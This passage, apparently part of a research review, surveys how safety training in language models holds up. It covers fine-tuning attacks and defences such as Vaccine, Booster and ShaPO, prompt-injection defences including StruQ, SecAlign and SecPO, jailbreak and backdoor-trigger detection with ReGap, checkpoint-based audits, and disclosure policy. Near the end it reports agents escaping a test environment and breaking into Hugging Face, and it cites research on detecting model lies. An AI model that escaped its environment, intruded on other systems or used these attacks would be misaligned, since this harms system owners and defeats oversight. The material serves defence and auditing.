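DPO had resisted the attacks best before fine-tuning, but its attack success rate also rose the most afterward, by an average of 27 percentage points. The models without added safety training became more vulnerable too, because fine-tuning eroded the safety training from their original developers. DPO's lead over those models shrank only from 38 to 30 points on the role-play attack and from 27 to 25 on the other, and it still had the lowest attack success rate of any method.

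The fall in needless refusals suggests that fine-tuning made the DPO models more willing to answer in general. This would fit the evidence that safety training mainly changes the first words of an answer, since fine-tuning on helpful answers could quickly change those words back.

A monitor can make up for much of the loss. Guan and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to spot harmful answers. On the fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B with DPO, blocking the answers that a probe flagged cut average attack success from 50.0% to 4.2%, with a small increase in needless refusals. This protects a model only while its provider hosts it, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the probe.

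### Defences against harmful fine-tuning

An attacker using a hosted fine-tuning service can mix harmful examples into an otherwise ordinary dataset. The resulting model may still do its stated job well, so testing it on that job wouldn't reveal the problem. Someone with enough access can also use reinforcement learning to remove a model's safeguards.

Filters can miss disguised examples, and the provider may not be allowed to inspect all of a customer's data. Alignment-stage defences therefore act before the customer's training begins, and try to make the model harder to corrupt. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) studied two such defences, Vaccine and Booster.

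Vaccine assumes that harmful fine-tuning works by shifting the model's internal activations. During safety training, it adds to the output of each attention layer (a part of the network that combines information from different tokens) a shift of

ρ × g / |g|

where g is the gradient of the loss on safe answers with respect to that output. This is the direction that raises the loss fastest, and ρ sets the size of the shift. The model has to learn to give the safe answer despite the disturbance, in the hope that it will also do so after a similar shift from fine-tuning.

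Booster works on the weights. At each step, it simulates a small harmful update and measures how much easier harmful answers become. Suppose the loss on a batch of harmful answers is 3.0, and one simulated step would lower it to 2.2. Booster tries to shrink that drop of 0.8, so that real harmful training makes slower progress. It does this by replacing the usual safety gradient with

g_safe + λ (g_harm − g′_harm)

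Here g_harm is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers at the current weights, g′_harm is the same gradient after the simulated step, and λ sets the strength of the defence. After the simulated step, the model returns to its original weights before the actual update.

Akram and colleagues combined Vaccine and Booster and tested them on Llama 2 7B, which they first trained to refuse and then fine-tuned on partly harmful data. The combination produced the least harmful text, scoring 0.315 on OpenAI's moderation tool. Booster alone kept the highest refusal rate, refusing five of the ten test prompts. The researchers ran each setting only once. They suggest that Vaccine mainly makes the content less harmful and Booster mainly preserves refusals, but they describe this as an observed pattern without statistical support. The combined method needs about four times as much computation per step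 as ordinary safety training, but the provider runs it only once, and customers' own training is unaffected.

Both defences are designed for small disturbances, so a determined attacker might still overcome them with more harmful data or longer training. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning to teach the original refusals, so it doesn't show whether refusals learned through DPO or RLHF would last longer.

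Yang and colleagues have built a related idea into DPO. Their method, ShaPO, takes the weights most closely tied to safety, looks for the small change to them that would raise the training loss the most, and trains the model to do well despite that change. Adding ShaPO to ordinary DPO on Llama 3 8B lowered average attack success on four unfamiliar benchmarks from 28.8% to 26.3% according to one judge, and from 16.9% to 14.1% according to the other. The much lower rates in the paper's main results come largely from combining ShaPO with DR-DPO, which was very effective by itself. The paper's experiments cover unfamiliar requests and false labels, but not resistance to later fine-tuning.

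## What knowledge of the training process gives attackers and auditors

GCG needs a model's weights and PAIR needs only its answers, but neither attack uses information about how the developer trained the model. Such information can make an attack stronger or an audit more thorough. The table lists four kinds, ordered from least to most information.

| Knowledge | What it adds | Who usually has it |
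|---|---|---|
| The training method | Which weaknesses to try first | Anyone, for many open models; often only in outline for closed ones |
| The reference model | What preference training changed | Anyone, if the developer released it; otherwise only the developer |
| The preference data | Which requests and attacks the training covered | The developer and its contractors; anyone, if the dataset is public |
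| Intermediate checkpoints | How the model changed during training | The developer; anyone, for a few fully open models |

The order is approximate, because people can have one kind of knowledge without the others. For example, Anthropic published its harmlessness data but not the models it trained on that data.

### The method

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the design of one defence, MELON. MELON protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document, email or web page that a model reads for its user. The user is the victim here, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker. MELON runs the model a second time with a dummy task in place of the user's request. If the model takes the same action in both runs, the document probably caused it.

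An automated attack against the defense MELON succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it, so most of the attack's success didn't depend on that knowledge. This is only a rough guide to the value of knowing a training method, because MELON runs outside the model and doesn't change its training.

Human attackers did well with little information too. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selection of tasks and defences, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

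In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker learned only from the model's replies, over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that didn't fail was a check in ordinary application code, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

### Jailbreaks as ranking errors

Someone who has the reference model can measure what later training changed. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, use this comparison to describe jailbreaks as ranking errors. They take a harmless and a harmful answer to the same prompt and subtract one implicit reward from the other. They leave out β, which doesn't affect the order:

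ReGap = log(π(harmless) / π_ref(harmless)) − log(π(harmful) / π_ref(harmful))

Suppose training raises the probability of a refusal from 0.1 to 0.8 and lowers that of a harmful answer from 0.2 to 0.01. ReGap is then log 8 − log 0.05, or about 5.1, so the refusal correctly has the higher implicit reward. Now suppose someone disguises the request, and the reference model's probabilities stay the same but the trained model's become 0.15 for the refusal and 0.4 for the harmful answer. ReGap is then log 1.5 − log 2, or about −0.3, so the harmful answer has the higher implicit reward.

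To test the measure on known faults, the researchers used five models with deliberate backdoors of the kind Rando and Tramèr studied. For each prompt, they used the model's output without the trigger as the harmless answer and its output with the trigger as the harmful one. The harmful answer ranked above the harmless one for about 20% of plain prompts, 40% of prompts with another model's trigger, and 99% of prompts with the true trigger.

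The 99% is less impressive than it looks because the harmful answers were ones the model had just written in response to the trigger, so they were bound to be fairly likely when the trigger was present. The 20% false-alarm rate would also be a problem for anyone screening prompts one at a time. If one prompt in a thousand contained the trigger, there would be about 200 false alarms for each correct one. ReGap seems more useful for testing a suspected trigger on a batch of prompts, since 99% is easy to tell from 40%, but an auditor would first have to suspect the right trigger.

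Given one successful and one failed jailbreak on Vicuna 13B, ReGap also picked out the successful one 97% of the time, compared with 82% for a measure based only on the harmful answer's probability. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase, which is a crude test.

A positive ReGap doesn't guarantee safety. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the gap stayed positive for every attacked prompt, yet about 5% of single attempts succeeded. Like the DPO margin in the failed run by Menezes and colleagues, ReGap compares changes in probability, not the final probabilities.

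An attacker may not need the exact reference model. Xie and colleagues replaced Llama 2 7B with TinyLlama, a much smaller public model, in attacks on Llama 2 7B Chat. The share of requests that succeeded within ten attempts stayed at 10.6%, though success on the first attempt fell from 4.8% to zero. Without a reference model, no requests succeeded. These attacks also needed the target model's probabilities for particular answers, which a closed service may not reveal. Access to both the reference model and the target model can also help someone undo safety training.

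### Reading a reward into any model

DPO trains the implicit reward directly, but Xie and colleagues apply the implicit reward to any model fine-tuned from a reference model. This is mathematically valid because any trained policy is the RLHF optimum for its own implicit reward, however the developer trained the policy.

The implicit reward can be computed equally well for a model fine-tuned on recipes, or for one whose safety training failed. It describes what training did to the model, which may differ from what the developer rewarded. After RLHF, differences in implicit reward match differences in the reward model's scores only if training reached the optimum, and real runs usually stop well short of it.

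Suppose a reward model correctly prefers refusals even when a harmful request arrives in an unusual format, but the policy never saw that format in training. ReGap could then be negative even though the reward model made no mistake, so it can't establish Xie and colleagues' claim that misspecified rewards are the primary cause of jailbreaks. An auditor with the reward model could use it to score the refusal and the harmful answer and find out whether the reward or the policy was at fault, but DPO leaves no separate reward model to check.

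Auditors can also compare a model before and after fine-tuning to learn about the training data. The method in *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that the two versions give to each possible next token, and lists the tokens that fine-tuning promoted. The method in *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) exaggerates the difference between the versions as they generate text, and it recovered planted facts word for word, including names and numbers. A regulator could use such methods to check a developer's account of its data. Anyone else with both models could use them too, which is a risk if the data are private.

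### The preference data

An attacker who can read the preference data before training can choose which labels to corrupt, and with DPO, this made a small amount of poisoned data much more effective. After training, anyone who can read the data can see which attacks the model was trained against.

Meta-SecAlign-70B is an open model that Meta trained with DPO to ignore instructions hidden in documents. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports that this training cut the success rate of ordinary hidden instructions from 18.7% to zero. But instructions meant to take effect later in the conversation still succeeded 11.8% of the time, always at the later turn. The training examples had only one turn, so someone who had read them could have predicted this weakness. The developer could use the same information to add multi-turn examples.

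An auditor with the data could also search for a backdoor trigger by looking for phrases that appear mainly in prompts with suspicious labels. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with only the ordinary interface did not.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators of commercial models rarely if ever receive training data, model internals or even basic documentation of the training. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. At the lowest, a developer would tell evaluators which subjects its safety training covered. At the highest, it would let them query the datasets and see the examples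 used to teach refusals, including adversarial prompts. A leak of those prompts could help attackers, so the paper suggests monitored systems and access that expires.

### Checkpoints

Few developers publish the checkpoints they save during training, but the Allen Institute does. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) uses the institute's public OLMo 2 models from before and after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. It also uses a series of Olmo 3 checkpoints from a 2,400-step reinforcement learning run.

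With such copies, an auditor can see when a problem appeared. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often twelve 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 gave unsafe answers. The versions include an ordinary assistant (Instruct) and one that reasons before answering (Think).

| Share of unsafe answers | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
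| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The two stages shown for each version are before and after DPO, and the rate rose between them in both versions. It fell again on SORRY-Bench after reinforcement learning. Someone who tested only the finished Instruct model would see a large improvement over the pretrained model but miss that the model was safer at an earlier stage. The comparison can't show that the DPO loss caused the increase, because the training data also changed between stages.

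### StruQ, SecAlign and the checkpoint audit

Researchers at Imperial College London used checkpoints to audit two defences against prompt injection. StruQ separates the user's request from the document with reserved markers, and a filter removes any copies of those markers from incoming text. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to carry out the request and ignore instructions in the document. SecAlign uses DPO on similar examples, in which the chosen answer does what the user asked and the rejected answer follows the hidden instruction.

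*May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that in earlier tests, known handwritten attacks on StruQ almost always failed, although GCG succeeded about 60% of the time. Even GCG had low or near-zero success rates against SecAlign, so DPO seemed a big improvement on supervised training.

In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues at Imperial (2025) rebuilt StruQ and SecAlign on three small open models and attacked 50 examples for each combination. Against SecAlign on Llama 3 8B, standard GCG succeeded 6% of the time, and only slightly more often when given as many steps as the audit used. With access to the checkpoints, success rose to as much as 100% against StruQ and 96% against SecAlign, which almost eliminated DPO's apparent advantage.

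Checkpoints help because training changes the weights a little at a time. An early checkpoint is nearly as vulnerable as the undefended model, and each later one behaves much like the one before. Someone with the whole series can therefore trace how a weakness changes as the defence develops, whereas the finished model offers an automated search little indication of where to begin. Yang and colleagues also found that their attacks gradually shifted the finished model's attention from the user's request to the hidden instruction.

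In the main test, the hidden instruction was only to print a fixed word, which is very different from stealing someone's emails. But the audit also succeeded on 80% of 20 examples with varied instructions, compared with 15% for standard GCG with the same number of steps. Using the checkpoints also raised the success rate of BEAST, another search method, from 0% to 80%.

An attacker normally has no checkpoints, so these results could have been artefacts of an unrealistic test. Two further experiments suggest otherwise:

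- **No access to the target's weights.** The researchers took an attack that they had developed on their own SecAlign model and tried it on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a separately released model with a newer version of the defence. It succeeded 63.9% of the time on 198 examples. An attack developed without checkpoints never succeeded. Attacks developed on Mistral or Qwen models didn't transfer either, so the two models probably need to be closely related.
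- **No checkpoints.** With only the original model's weights and those of its defended version, the researchers succeeded on 90% of 20 examples. The sample is small, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

The second result makes the order in the table at the start of this section less clear. If an attacker has both the starting model and the finished one, keeping the checkpoints secret may offer little protection.

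### Publication and secrecy

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures it. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) trace modern computer security's preference for openness to this principle. They accept that hiding a design can slow attackers, but they warn against making secrecy the main protection, because the developer may then overestimate how secure the system is and outsiders can't help find its flaws.

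The later history of StruQ and SecAlign supports this view. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues broke StruQ in every case they tried. Their attacks also succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 2% for a fixed set of attacks. They didn't use training checkpoints, so these defences would not have stayed safe for long even if the Imperial team had stayed silent.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that Meta-SecAlign gives essentially no protection against attackers who adapt. This kind of training may still hinder attackers with fewer attempts. In *CounterSteer* (2026), SecAlign-style DPO cut attack success on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, from 67% to 16% when the attacker had six rounds to improve each attempt.

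Publication also led to repairs. In October 2026, Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, who helped develop both StruQ and SecAlign, co-authored a new defence, *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026). *SecPO* attributes part of Meta-SecAlign's weakness to DPO itself. DPO keeps the policy close to the reference model, which in this case is the undefended model that obeys hidden instructions.

Their loss keeps the reference model but shows it the document without the hidden instruction. Su and colleagues' E-DPO used a similar idea for harmful requests. If s is the amount by which the hidden instruction shifts the undefended model's log odds towards the bad answer, then

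new gap = DPO's gap − βs

At the start of training, DPO's gap is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. With β = 0.1 and s = 20, the new gap is −2 and the weight is 0.88. Training therefore concentrates on the examples where the undefended model is easiest to mislead. Each pair still pushes the model's parameters in the same direction as under DPO, and only the strength of the push changes.

The other fix is to train on much stronger attacks. An automated attacker improves the attack in each training example over up to 240 attempts. The table gives results for Qwen3.6 27B on AgentDojo, a test in which models use tools such as email. The attacker had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 tasks.

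| | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 81.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign's method | 78.8% |
| SecPO with stronger training attacks | 8.8% |

The model remained about as useful on ordinary tasks. In separate tests, training against stronger attacks cut attack success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and replacing the DPO loss cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. The test attacks all differed from the one used in training, which is encouraging. But StruQ and SecAlign also did well against the attacks their developers tried, and nobody has yet had much time to break SecPO. Chen and colleagues have released the model, code and training data, which should make it easier to try.

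Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, argue for openness using a theoretical model in which honest researchers and criminals choose which systems to search for flaws. The first to find a flaw either reports or exploits it. Suppose five equally skilled people search a closed system, so each has a 20% chance of being first. If the flaw is worth 1 to an honest researcher and 10 to a criminal, their expected rewards are 0.2 and 2. If searching costs 0.5, only the criminal has a reason to search. Park and Park prove that closed systems are therefore more likely to be attacked successfully than open ones, provided that there are enough searchers, criminals tend to gain more from a flaw, and at least some honest researchers can examine open systems for free.

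The proof assumes that a flaw is dealt with once an honest researcher finds it first. That is reasonable for a bug the owner can patch, but nobody has a complete patch for jailbreaks or prompt injection. Yang and colleagues also point out that a fix may never reach copies of an open model that other people have fine-tuned and deployed. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues more generally that publication does less good when flaws are harder to fix. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) reviews earlier security research arguing that disclosure matters less if attackers already have the information.

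*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives more weight to the benefits of open models, because outsiders can inspect them and find flaws that a closed release would hide. Hall and colleagues also favour transparency, but they identify two difficulties that computer security hasn't faced in the same form. A model's behaviour depends on training data that may be private, and publishing a measure used in training can make that measure easier to exploit. For example, a public reward model would let anyone practise writing answers that it overrates.

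These arguments support publishing the method, the measured success rates and the general reason for a failure. They give much less support to publishing working attack texts or a company's private adversarial prompts. Attackers can use these immediately, and other developers would learn little more from them. Security researchers usually report flaws that a developer can fix privately first, then publish after a delay.

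Deciding what is safe to publish can be hard. Yang and colleagues say their audit method has a low risk of misuse because few people other than developers have the checkpoints. Their experiment without checkpoints weakens that argument, at least for open models.

Developers can also give auditors unpublished information, though so far they have often given very little. Goyal and colleagues describe the aftermath of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven agreed questions. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

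Partial access to a model can be useful to an auditor. Goyal and colleagues trained small detectors to recognise lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one layer of the model's internal activations was crucial, but further layers added little and didn't always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. The study didn't cover preference data or checkpoints, so the evidence of their value to auditors still comes mainly from individual cases like the Imperial audit.
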